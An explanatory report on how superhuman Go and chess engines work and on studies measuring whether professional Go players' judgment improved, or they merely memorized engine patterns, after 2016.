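# Go and chess professionals' judgment after superhuman engines

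## How engines passed the best players and what they tell them

A chess or Go engine is a program that plays the game and evaluates positions. It is superhuman if it reliably beats the best humans. Chess engines reached that level around 2000, and Go engines in 2016 and 2017. Superhuman programs for both games now run on ordinary computers, and professionals routinely train with them. Go professionals spend several hours a day playing against engines and analyzing games with them, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

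An engine gives moves and numbers without reasons, so a player can adopt a better move without knowing why it is better. This leaves open how years of training with engines have affected professionals' judgment: whether they play better, whether they understand the engine's evaluations or copy them, whether their play has become more original or more alike, and whether they can still tell when an engine is wrong.

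### The two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it by filling the last empty crossing next to it or its group. The game ends when both players pass. Wu (2019) gives the scoring in a footnote to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the engine KataGo. Players score one point for each crossing they occupy or surround at the end, White gets komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for playing second, and the higher total wins. The half point prevents ties.

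In Go, a joseki is a studied sequence of moves in a corner of the board that players consider fair to both sides. The weaker player places handicap stones on the board before play starts, and their number measures the gap in strength.

In chess, pieces move and capture on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate (an attack on the king that the king cannot escape), and many games between strong players end in a draw. Players have long counted material in pawns, and chess engines evaluate positions in the same unit. An evaluation of +1.5 means that White stands about as well as if a pawn and a half ahead. Analysts also use the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. Notes from the University at Buffalo on measuring chess play use two statistics that recur throughout this subject: how many centipawns a player's moves lose compared with the engine's best moves, and how often the player's move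 is the engine's first choice.

### From Deep Blue to a program on every desk

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 over six games. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, but that hardly matters now because chess programs kept improving for the next two decades, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) recounts.

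Go engines took much longer to pass the best players. The board allows some 10^170 positions (Hassabis 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*), and earlier programs had reached only strong amateur level. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game startled the commentators. The engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and Lee needed more than twelve minutes to reply (Dean 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

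A stronger version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and that May it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in Wuzhen. Ke Jie opened the first game by taking a corner at the 3-3 point. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, remark that human players rarely made this placement and that AlphaGo favoured it. Ke Jie had therefore already begun to borrow from the engine when he played against it. DeepMind then withdrew AlphaGo from competition and published 50 games that the program had played against itself.

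All these versions had learned at least partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, used none. It knew only the rules, started with random moves and improved by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat the 60–0 version by 89 games to 11. Two months later, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In 100 games against Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, it won 28 and drew the rest.

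The free programs probably mattered more to working professionals than any of these matches. AlphaGo's published games show what it did in its own positions, whereas a player with an engine at home can enter a position from last night's game and get an evaluation in seconds. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who uses these engines for practice and review, writes in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Go players have had open-source superhuman engines since 2017, along with interactive displays for exploring the engines' choices. One of the first was Leela Zero, an online project that spread the work of replicating DeepMind's method over many machines and several years.

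KataGo greatly reduced the computing power the method needed. DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors for several days. Wu trained KataGo to superhuman strength in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards, and released the code and the trained networks.

### How an engine reaches a verdict

Older chess engines, including Deep Blue and the Stockfish of 2016, scored positions with a formula that people wrote. The score was a weighted sum of features that chess players would recognise, such as material, piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A fast search looked ahead through millions of positions, assuming that each side would always pick the line best for itself. In principle, someone could trace the final score back to one position at the end of one line, and from there to a list of named features. That list was in chess terms, though hardly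 anyone would call it an explanation of a grandmaster's move.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo replaced the formula with a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in the position and outputs a probability for every legal move, which works as a list of proposals. It also outputs a single number, the value, which estimates who is winning on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

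The engine then tests the proposals by searching. It runs several hundred or several thousand short simulations, and each of them follows the same course:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the simulation moves down the tree of variations examined so far. At every turn it takes the move with the highest score under the rule given below.
2. When it arrives at a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates that position once, supplying proposals and a value.
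3. The value travels back up the path. Every move on the path adds one to its count of visits and takes the new value into its average.

The selection rule is the heart of it. For each candidate move a, the engine computes

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average of all the values found so far beneath the move, from the perspective of the player who makes it. P(a) is the probability the network initially gave the move. N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all the candidates, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Wu sets c to 1.1 in KataGo.

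The first term rewards moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has explored little so far. This bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search mostly follows the network's proposals early on and follows results later.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a position has three candidate moves and the engine has run 16 simulations, so √N is 4.

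| Move | P(a) | Visits N(a) | Average Q(a) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The bonus for B is 1.1 × 0.10 × 4 / (1 + 1), or 0.22. The network gave B a low prior, but its one visit returned a good value and its bonus is still high, so the seventeenth simulation goes there. If the network rates the new position at +0.40, B's average rises to 0.30 and its score to about 0.45, and it gets the next simulation too. If the new value were −0.60 instead, the average would drop to −0.20 and the score to about −0.05, and the search would turn to C.

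When the search ends, AlphaGo Zero at full strength plays the move with the most visits. If the search stopped now, that would still be A. B has to keep producing good values over many more visits before it overtakes A. An engine can find a move that looks absurd at first sight in the same way. A tiny P(a) delays the discovery, but good results eventually outweigh it.

The win rate on a player's screen comes from these averages. An average of 0.10 on the scale from −1 to +1 corresponds to a win rate of 55%, and 0.30 to 65%.

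In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues tested the program's neural network in a tournament without search, so that it simply played the move it rated highest. It earned a rating of 3,055, a little below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. With search, the same network earned 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins three games in four. Most of what makes the engine's evaluation superhuman therefore comes from averaging over a great many positions, nearly all of which the player using the engine will never look at.

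AlphaGo Zero's network developed its judgment through self-play, with 4.9 million games in the first three days. Training repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its proposed moves closer to those the search chose, and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual results. Nothing in this procedure pushes the network towards human concepts, but it rediscovered many of them, including several standard joseki. It later came to prefer corner variations that no professional had known. It learned ladders late, although these capturing sequences, which can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn.

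Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero's strategy may differ in kind from the human one.

### What appears on the screen

KataGo's documentation prints the output for a real position. Black has started with two handicap stones, at Q4 and C4 (the letters name columns, the numbers rows). White has played P5, Black has answered at P6, and it is White's turn. Stripped of its technical fields, the output amounts to this:

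| Item | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Move for White | Q5 | D4 |
| Visits, out of 500 | 495 | 2 |
| Black's win rate | 86.7% | 93.7% |
| Black's lead in points | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Expected continuation | R5, Q6, P4, O5 and six more moves | Q5 |

The percentages evidently show Black's chances of winning, so White wants them low. The engine's output shows that White should play Q5, and that D4 would lower White's win rate by about seven percentage points and lose about four points on the board, although the figures for D4 are based on only two visits.

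The win rate estimates a side's chance of winning if play continues at the engine's level, because the network learned it from the engine's own games. It does not predict how two humans would fare from the same position. For the lead, KataGo at first displayed the average final margin in games against itself, which players misread as the number of points by which one side was ahead. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, the forum user emerus objected that by this measure one side was more than five points behind by move 41 in about one professional game in ten, which he found ludicrous. KataGo's author offered to train the network instead on the number of points that would make the winning chances even, which is how the current documentation defines the lead.

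None of this output explains why a move is good. A Go teacher might tell a pupil that Q5 connects to White's stone at P5 and separates Black's stones at Q4 and P6, so Black has to defend each one separately. The pupil can see this on the board and easily apply it in other games. The continuation comes closest to such an explanation, but it shows the replies the engine expects, and a puzzled player usually wants to know about a different one.

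The player can learn more by trying the other reply, and then further moves, and getting a new evaluation each time. The table also shows that if White plays elsewhere, the expected answer is for Black to take Q5, which suggests that the point matters to both sides. KataGo can also display its forecast of who will own each point at the end of the game, which shows where on the board a bad move did its damage. Wu added this forecast to help train the network. He reasons that a win or a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the result, whereas an ownership forecast locates the mistake. The forecast presumably helps human students in a similar way. But players must still work out the reasons from the data without the engine's help, and they may fail to.

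To reconstruct an evaluation is to reach the engine's verdict by one's own reasoning, well enough to predict how it changes when the position changes. The prediction is the most important part, because a strong player can find a plausible explanation for almost any move after seeing that the engine recommends it. If the explanation for Q5 is right, the move should lose much of its value when a black stone is added nearby that keeps Q4 and P6 connected whatever White does. A player can test the explanation by committing to that prediction before switching the engine back on. A player who can only repeat that Q5 is the move has remembered it, which is useful if the same position comes up again.

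### Three abilities

Reconstruction is part of an independent standpoint, the broader ability to judge positions without the engine, explain its evaluations and notice when it is wrong. "Judgment" is too vague a term to measure, but these three abilities can be tested, and they need separate tests because a player might have one and lack another.

There is plenty of evidence about how well professionals play unaided, because Go and chess tournaments forbid players to consult an engine during play and records of professional games go back a long way. But a professional who memorized twenty opening moves from an engine the evening before still counts as playing unaided under the rules, so good opening moves are weaker evidence of judgment than good moves in positions that nobody has prepared.

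**Explaining verdicts.** Asking players whether they understand a verdict is a poor test, for the reason just given. It is better to change the position and ask them for a prediction. Players who can't explain a verdict deserve some allowance, though, because strong players couldn't always explain their best moves before engines existed either. Fortune (2016), reporting AlphaGo's first win over a professional, wrote that good Go players have to sense the best moves. The inability to put a verdict into words may be an old feature of expertise that engines have exposed.

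Catching engine errors is the hardest of the three abilities to study. A superhuman program rarely makes errors, and a test can't detect them if it uses the same engine as the judge. It needs another source of truth, such as an exact solution of the position or a game played out to the end. Lee Sedol's win in game four shows at least that AlphaGo made errors in 2016. A player can be excellent at the first ability and hopeless at this one, having learned to assume that the engine is right whenever they disagree with its choice. That is a sensible working rule, but it would make the player miss the rare exceptions.

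The result of a game is a check that does not depend on an engine's evaluation. The rules of chess define checkmate, and Go players count the points at the end of a game. The engines themselves learned from who won. But results are a limited measure of human progress because they only compare players with each other. If two players train with the same program and improve by the same amount, their results against each other will not change. Researchers who want to know whether the whole profession plays better have therefore had to grade individual moves, and only an engine is strong enough to do that.

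## Whether professional Go moves got better after 2016

Professional Go players play better openings than they did before 2016, as judged by the engines they now train with. Minkyu Shin's group and Sukwoong Choi's group each found this using different engines and collections of games. The value and cause of the improvement are harder to determine, because AlphaGo's victory and the first superhuman engine for home use came within a year of each other.

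### Seventy years of moves on one scale

The longest record comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They collected professional games from 1950 to 2021 and had KataGo grade the first 60 moves of each, more than 5.8 million moves in all. In every position KataGo searched for its own best move. The researchers then compared the win rate after that move with the win rate after the move the professional had played. This gives each human move a score, the Decision Quality Index:

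DQI = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's best move would leave a player with a 52% win rate and the move the player chose leaves 47%, the chosen move loses five percentage points and has an index of 95. The index compares each move with the best one available, so a player who is losing badly still gets 100 for finding the engine's choice. Professionals found the engine's choice on about 40% of the moves in the sample.

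The researchers took each player's median score in each year and estimated how much the year itself raised or lowered it, after allowing for lasting differences between players. These estimates stay almost flat for 66 years, then climb steeply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers were surprised by the flat period because they had expected more progress before engines arrived.

Because the calculation allows for differences between players, the yearly line follows changes within careers. If every generation had entered the profession stronger than the last and then stayed level, that progress would appear as differences between players, and the line would still be flat. The flat line before 2016 therefore doesn't show that the professionals of 2015 were no better than those of 1950. The rise after 2016 means that people who were already professionals improved, because an influx of stronger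 newcomers could not explain it.

In a regression on all the moves, ordinary moves played after superhuman engines appeared scored 0.598 points higher than earlier ones by the same player at the same point in the game. The novel move in each game, the first to make it differ from every recorded game, gained more. Each game has only one novel move, so ordinary moves make up nearly the whole sample.

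### What six-tenths of a point is worth

A gain of 0.6 on a scale of 100 is larger than it looks, because professional moves all score near the top of the scale. For comparison, an earlier paper by members of the same group, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), defined the human–AI gap as the number of win-rate points a move loses against the engine's best move, so a gap of 5 equals an index of 95. The paper used the engine Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves that South Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average move lost 3.49 points. Half of the moves lost less than 1.68 and a quarter less than 0.39, so a minority of moves with large losses accounts for much of the average.

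To check whether a small gap goes with good play, the researchers compared winners with losers. Over the first 150 moves of a game, winners' moves lost 3.43 points on average and losers' moves lost 3.88, a difference of 0.45 points. Professionals appear to have improved since 2016 by more than this difference between winners and losers.

The two figures are only roughly comparable. KataGo produced one and Leela Zero the other, and two engines can give the same position different win rates. One figure covers professionals over seven decades, the other South Koreans over six years. The 0.6 is an estimate adjusted for the player and the move number, while 3.43 and 3.88 are plain averages.

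They also cover different stretches of the game, which matters because win-rate losses add up. A player's win rate falls by what their own moves lose and rises by what their opponent's moves lose. Each player makes 75 of the first 150 moves, so a difference of 0.45 percentage points per move adds up to about 34 points, enough to raise a player's win rate from 50% to 84%. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a difference of 0.6 points per move adds up to 18 points, for a win rate of 68%. By this rough estimate, a professional of the newer standard would leave the opening with a clear advantage over one of the older standard, but a much smaller advantage than the eventual winner of a typical game has by move 150.

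### AlphaGo's victory or a program to study with

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave professionals five games to study, but they could not run the program themselves. Their moves should have improved in 2016 if studying those games was enough, or later if they needed an engine to analyze positions at home.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) built their study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, around a February 2017 update to the Go program Leela that used AlphaGo's approach. They consider the updated version the first public program stronger than the best humans. Leela's developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, wanted to understand deep learning and had no interest in playing Go. The release was therefore not a response to anything happening among professionals, and there is no obvious reason their play would have changed at that date without it.

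The study, published in the *Strategic Management Journal*, covers the first thirty moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. The researchers used Leela Zero to grade every move, then averaged the win-rate points lost across each player's fifteen moves in each game. They compared the same players before and after February 2017, adjusting for the strength of their opponents.

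Professionals lost an average of 2.47 points per move before the release and 0.756 points less after it, a reduction of about 30%. When the researchers allowed for a trend, they found that play had been improving by a negligible 0.007 points a quarter before the release and that the rate was 0.116 points a quarter higher after it. The estimated gain was about 0.2 points in the spring of 2017 and grew afterwards. This gradual improvement looks more like the result of study than of a single shock.

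Large mistakes also became rarer. The researchers counted an error whenever a move left a player's win rate at least ten points lower than after that player's previous move. Errors fell by 33.7%, from about one in every six openings to one in nine. The largest single loss in an opening shrank by 21.9%, from roughly 6.5 points to 5.1.

The researchers also checked whether any practice program would have had this effect. Crazy Stone, a Go program from 2015, was rated just below 2,000 on a scale where the best humans were rated about 3,800. Professionals' moves did not improve after it came out. This fits the idea that professionals learned from an engine's superior moves and that extra practice alone did little. But they may have hardly used a program that weak, in which case the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of practice.

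The February 2017 date makes it hard to separate the two explanations, because AlphaGo won 60 online games the month before and DeepMind published AlphaGo's games against itself that May. Players who improved during 2017 could have been studying those games.

In their 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues divided their South Korean games into three periods: before AlphaGo's match with Lee, from the match to the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and after that release. The gap hardly changed between the first two periods. It fell clearly in the third, almost entirely in moves 1 to 50.

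South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before the age of 29, which provided a comparison group. Serving professionals could enter at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor a computer fast enough to study with engines. Those who were serving when engines became available, and went without them for at least six months, showed no significant improvement. After October 2017, the other players' gap shrank by 0.278 points more than theirs. Between AlphaGo's match and that date, the difference was 0.076 points, which could easily be chance. To test whether army life itself was the cause, the study also examined players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found no significant effect on their moves.

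The estimate for the middle period is imprecise (standard error 0.133), so AlphaGo's games may have helped a little, by an amount the comparison could not detect. Still, a separate set of figures points to the same date. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Leela study, estimated quarter by quarter how much more some groups of players improved than others. The table gives this extra improvement in win-rate points per move, measured from the first quarter of 2017.

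| Period | Younger players over older | China and South Korea over Japan |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2017 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| July–September 2017 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| October–December 2017 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| January–March 2018 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| April–June 2018 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| July–September 2018 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| October–December 2018 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2019 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The values in both columns are small and unsteady in 2017 and settle at a higher level from January 2018, a few months after Leela Zero came out. Leela's release in February 2017 may have started the improvement, but most of it seems to have followed Leela Zero and the programs that display its analysis, such as Lizzie. The timing fits the arrival of study tools much better than AlphaGo's victory.

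Shin and colleagues go further and conclude that professionals improved once they could see an engine's reasoning and not just its moves. The displays showed candidate moves, win rates and expected continuations, so "reasoning" is a generous description. Players with an engine at home could also practise on their own positions as often as they liked, and the timing isn't enough to determine whether the extra information or the extra practice caused the improvement.

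### Who improved, and in which part of the game

Nobody kept records of which professionals used an engine or for how long, so Choi's group compared players who were more likely to have used one with players who were less likely to. The results were what one would expect if engines were responsible, but this evidence is indirect. Treacy (2025) overstated it in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, the University at Albany's announcement of the study, by writing that the findings "proved" that AI helps people learn.

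Choi and colleagues split the players at age 27, the median when Leela came out. The two groups had played about equally well before the release, with no sign of diverging. Afterwards the younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than the older ones, depending on which factors the model controlled for. When the researchers used three age groups, the youngest improved most, followed by the middle group. Older players also had engines, so these differences probably understate how much an engine helps someone who would otherwise have none.

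The researchers compared countries on the assumption that Japanese professionals took up engines more slowly than those in China and South Korea. AlphaGo had played its famous matches in South Korea and China, and an expert told the researchers that people in Japan regard Go as an art form. Google searches for AlphaGo were also far rarer in Japan, although they are a questionable measure of interest in China because the government blocks Google there. In the 2021 version of the study, players in China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points per move more than players in Japan.

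Strong players benefited nearly as much as weak ones. The top tenth reduced their losses by up to 44.8%, and the bottom fifth by up to 49.3%. By contrast, Choi's group recounts, Gaessler and Piezunka found that the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players who were weaker than the machines. A superhuman engine is stronger than everyone, so even the world's best player can learn from it.

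The improvement was greatest in the opening. Over moves 1 to 30, Choi and colleagues found that younger players improved by 0.209 points per move more than older ones. The difference was 0.156 over moves 1 to 120 and 0.053 over moves 1 to 180, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Each range includes the opening, so these averages understate how much the difference shrank later in the game. The published figures imply a difference of about 0.16 points per move for moves 31 to 60, about 0.12 for moves 91 to 120 and almost nothing for moves 121 to 150.

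The South Korean games, by contrast, showed no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140. Both findings can be right, since younger players may have pulled ahead of older ones in the middle game while the average stayed the same, for instance because the older players were getting worse with age.

Choi's group offers two explanations for why the improvement was concentrated in the opening. First, the board is emptiest then and players have the most moves to choose from, so they used to rely on convention, and an engine has the most to correct. Second, a professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine sees similar openings 100 times but each middle game only once. This repetition helps the player remember moves as well as understand them. Memory may also explain the group's finding that moves improved most in games between two young players, since two people who have studied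 the same engine lines can follow them together for longer.

### The engine as its own yardstick

All these studies use an engine to grade people who learned from engines. A player who copies the engine's first choice gets a perfect score by definition, whether or not the move is good. After Leela's release, players matched that choice more often in the first thirty moves of a game, and the match rate rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. Choi and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence that the players learned from engines, but it also means that some of the measured improvement is greater similarity to an engine. Whether that similarity makes the moves better depends on whether the engine is right.

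Moves closer to these programs' choices are surely better on average, since the programs beat every human. Professionals' scores rose whether KataGo or Leela Zero rated the moves, so the rise isn't due to a quirk of one program. The two might still share a preference, because both learned by playing themselves, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Shin and colleagues add that scores also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, so exact copying cannot account for the whole gain.

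Their 2020 paper includes two further checks on the measure. One uses an online tournament game from September 2020, in which a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine against a leading player. She confessed two months later. Over her first 50 moves in that game she lost an average of 1.02 points per move, against 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. This shows that the measure can detect engine moves, but a measure of pure likeness to engines would have done that too, so the case doesn't answer the objection. The other check, a comparison between winners and losers, is much more useful because the result of a game doesn't depend on an engine's evaluation.

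Win rates are also a flawed unit because they react strongly to mistakes in a close game and hardly at all in a decided one. In the KataGo output described earlier, White's second-choice move lost four points on the board but only seven percentage points of win rate, because Black was already well ahead. The same four-point loss would normally lower the win rate much more in an even game. This may partly explain why professionals' measured losses are highest in the middle of a game and fall towards the end, when one side is often so far ahead that its mistakes barely change the win rate. Shin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of the positions and the number of moves left to choose from.

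This could also distort the comparison over time. If both players now handle the opening better, more games should still be close at move 60, and the same middle-game mistake will then lower a player's win rate more than it used to. Professionals could therefore have improved in the middle game even if the averages don't show it. The opening figures are more reliable because few games are decided that early. Grading moves by the points they lose on the board, which KataGo also estimates, would avoid most of the problem.

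Game results are a way to check for improvement without an engine. Younger players, who improved most by the engine's measure, won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% over the next three years. Some of that increase is due to age, since teenagers get stronger and older professionals decline. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate the gain at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that gain.

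Their estimates also show that when a player's first fifteen moves lost one point less per move on average, the player's chance of winning was 2.6 percentage points higher. At that rate, the full improvement of 0.756 points per move would add about two wins per hundred games against human opponents who had not improved. On Leela Zero's scale, the same improvement adds up to an advantage of eleven win-rate points by move 30. An engine playing itself would keep most of that advantage, but professionals keep less of it because they still have well over a hundred moves to play and lose several points on many of them.

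## Whether Go players memorized engine moves or learned to judge

Professionals could have improved their openings by understanding engines' moves or by memorizing them. The game records show that players did not memorize whole openings move by move. But players could still have memorized local patterns, which make up much of a Go opening, and the published tests of move quality cannot distinguish such memorization from judgment.

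### What the memorization hypothesis predicts

The memorization hypothesis is that professionals improved only by remembering and repeating engine moves. Shin and colleagues tested it in their 2023 study of seventy years of games, and they describe two ways a player might do this. The player could learn a sequence of engine moves from the start of the game, or learn the engine's best move for every position likely to come up. Either way, the improvement should end where the memorized material ends. For example, a player who has learned twelve moves of an engine's opening should play those twelve better than in 2015, but should play the rest no better.

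*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a comparison between human moves in 300 years of recorded Go games and the choices of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. The humans and the engine agreed more and more often over the centuries, and agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such an engine became public. Brinkmann's group suggests that players may have copied engine solutions and kept using them, but players who had learned to judge positions better would also agree with a strong engine more often.

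Choi and colleagues found a more telling pattern when they also counted how often players chose one of the engine's top three or top five moves. After Leela's release, younger players' use of the engine's first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, but the difference was only 2.5 points for the top three moves and 1.8 for the top five. Younger players' use of the second to fifth choices therefore fell by 1.3 points relative to older players'. Early in a game, those five moves are often nearly equal in value. Better judgment helps a player avoid bad moves, but remembering the engine's list gives a player more reason to swap one good move for another that the engine ranks first.

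### Three tests of move quality

If professionals improved only by repeating the engine's best moves, their other moves should not have improved. Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and recalculated the yearly trend for the remaining 60%. They found a similar rise after 2016, so exact copying of first choices cannot be the whole explanation. The paper does not divide the improvement between the two groups of moves.

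A move can also differ from KataGo's first choice and still come from memory. Many professionals studied with Leela Zero, whose first choice is not always KataGo's, and the displays also show second and third choices. For example, a hypothetical player makes 30 moves in the opening. Twelve match KataGo's first choice, and the other 18 lose an average of two win-rate points each. The player then memorizes an engine's second choice for six of those 18 positions, and each of these moves now loses only 0.2 points. The average loss over the 18 moves falls from 2.0 to 1.4, although the player's judgment has not improved.

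Shin and colleagues also tested whether play improved after games stopped resembling earlier ones. They reason that players could not have memorized the best move for a position they had never met. More than half of the novel moves in the data came before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier recorded game. The researchers split the first 60 moves into six blocks of ten and looked for improvement in each. Moves 1 to 20 had improved, as the memorization hypothesis predicts, but so had moves 21 to 50. They do not list moves 51 to 60 as improved.

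This is good evidence that professionals do more than recite complete openings. Players can reach a known position through a new sequence by placing the same stones in a different order, but that is unlikely to explain much of the novelty at move 40.

However, the later moves might have improved because the earlier ones did. If both players get through the first 20 moves without a serious mistake, they may reach a position with fewer ways to go wrong, and their scores for moves 21 to 50 would rise even if their judgment had not changed. Engine openings could instead lead to harder positions, in which case the scores would understate the players' progress. The study compares moves by their number in the game, but a player at move 35 in 2019 may have faced an easier or harder problem than one at move 35 in 2009. A fairer comparison would match positions by difficulty.

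For the remaining test, Shin and colleagues examined how players reply when an opponent leaves the engine's line. In their example, Black and White each begin with the engine's first choice, and then Black plays something else. If White has only memorized the line, White's reply should be no better than it would have been before engines. The researchers found that such replies had also improved.

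This test probably covers very early moves, because the researchers' example suggests that they counted only the first departure in each game. Even if players matched the engine on 70% of their early moves, far above the 40% average for the whole sample, one of them would have departed by the fifth move in 83% of games. Most of the board is still empty by then, and professionals know a standard reply to almost any sensible move. The test shows that players can cope when a memorized line breaks off, but they may do so by switching to another memorized line.

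### The case that players only learned new patterns

TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who critiqued this study in a 2025 essay, accepts that the scores rose but concludes that engines have had minimal effect on human performance. The disagreement is about how people memorize Go.

Chess players can usefully memorize positions of the whole board, because the board is small and every part of it matters to the next move. A new move can therefore leave a player in an unfamiliar position. Go players occupy the corners and sides first, leaving the centre mostly empty, and early moves in one corner have little effect on the others. They memorize sequences for individual corners, called joseki, and never try to memorize the whole board.

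Such a player can know every move of a game that nobody has played before, because memorized sequences can be combined in so many ways. Someone who knows ten joseki can play 10,000 combinations of them across the four corners, and many more if the players leave a corner unfinished and return to it later. TuesdayBornWhale describes a practice game that had reached move 36. From move 7 on, it matched no game in a database of 80,000, yet both players had memorized every move they made for that part of the board.

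If most professional openings are like this, a novel move in Shin and colleagues' sense does not show that the players have stopped relying on memory. The improvement at moves 21 to 50 could come from both players repeating memorized moves in the third and fourth corners. A departure from the engine's first choice doesn't show that they have stopped relying on memory either. TuesdayBornWhale says that early positions almost always offer more than ten moves that are about equally good, and that strong players more or less know which ones engines like. An opponent who picks the engine's fourth choice would therefore not surprise a strong player.

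TuesdayBornWhale also questions how much the opening matters. In a typical tournament game, the author makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60, and these matter less on average than later ones. This fits the small effect of better openings on results, about two extra wins per hundred games. Citing the 2021 version of the South Korean study, TuesdayBornWhale adds that players did not improve at all after move 60, when games are usually decided. The author concludes that professionals copy engine patterns but don't understand them well enough to play better once the patterns end.

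The author thinks engines can be useful for learning and knows individual players who have clearly improved with them. A year before writing the essay, the author would have guessed that humans as a whole were getting slightly better.

### Where the improvement stops

The criticism of the three tests is largely right. Shin and colleagues ruled out memory of whole sequences and whole positions, but not of local patterns. TuesdayBornWhale reports that the researchers acknowledge in their appendix that their measure of novelty is somewhat too simple for Go. Shin and colleagues also claim less than the essay implies. They conclude that memorization cannot be the sole explanation, so it could still explain most of the improvement.

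The claim about move 60 is weaker. It goes back to *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), which followed South Korean games from beginning to end and found improvement in moves 1 to 50 but none in moves 51 to 140. However, the paper says it numbers each player's moves separately, so a player's 50th move is the 99th or 100th move of the game. On that count, professionals improved until about move 100, well into the part of the game that TuesdayBornWhale considers decisive.

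The mistake is understandable because a footnote in Shin and colleagues' 2023 paper, which numbers the moves of the whole game, cites the earlier study for the statement that learning from engines seems concentrated in moves 1 to 60. The correction also answers a question in the essay, where TuesdayBornWhale asks why professionals lose the most win rate between moves 30 and 60 if the critical decisions come later, and suspects a flaw in the measure. Each player's moves are counted separately, so these are moves 61 to 120 of the game, where a Go player would expect the largest losses.

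Exactly where the improvement ends is still uncertain, because the blocks of moves that improved in the 2023 study stop at move 50. Even if professionals' play improved up to about move 100, they may not have judged the middle game better. In the subset of games for which Choi's group had a time stamp for every move, players spent less time on moves 1 to 30 and more on moves 60 to 120 after engines arrived. A professional who plays the opening from memory has more time to think about the first big fight. Some of the improvement around moves 60 to 100 could come from that extra time, which would be an indirect benefit of training with engines.

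The lack of improvement after move 100 is also less certain than it looks, because win rates barely change when a player makes a mistake in a nearly decided game. A real improvement in endgame technique might therefore hardly affect them. A single point matters much more in an even game. TuesdayBornWhale's home computer estimates White's win rate on an empty board at 60% with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, a difference of 16 percentage points.

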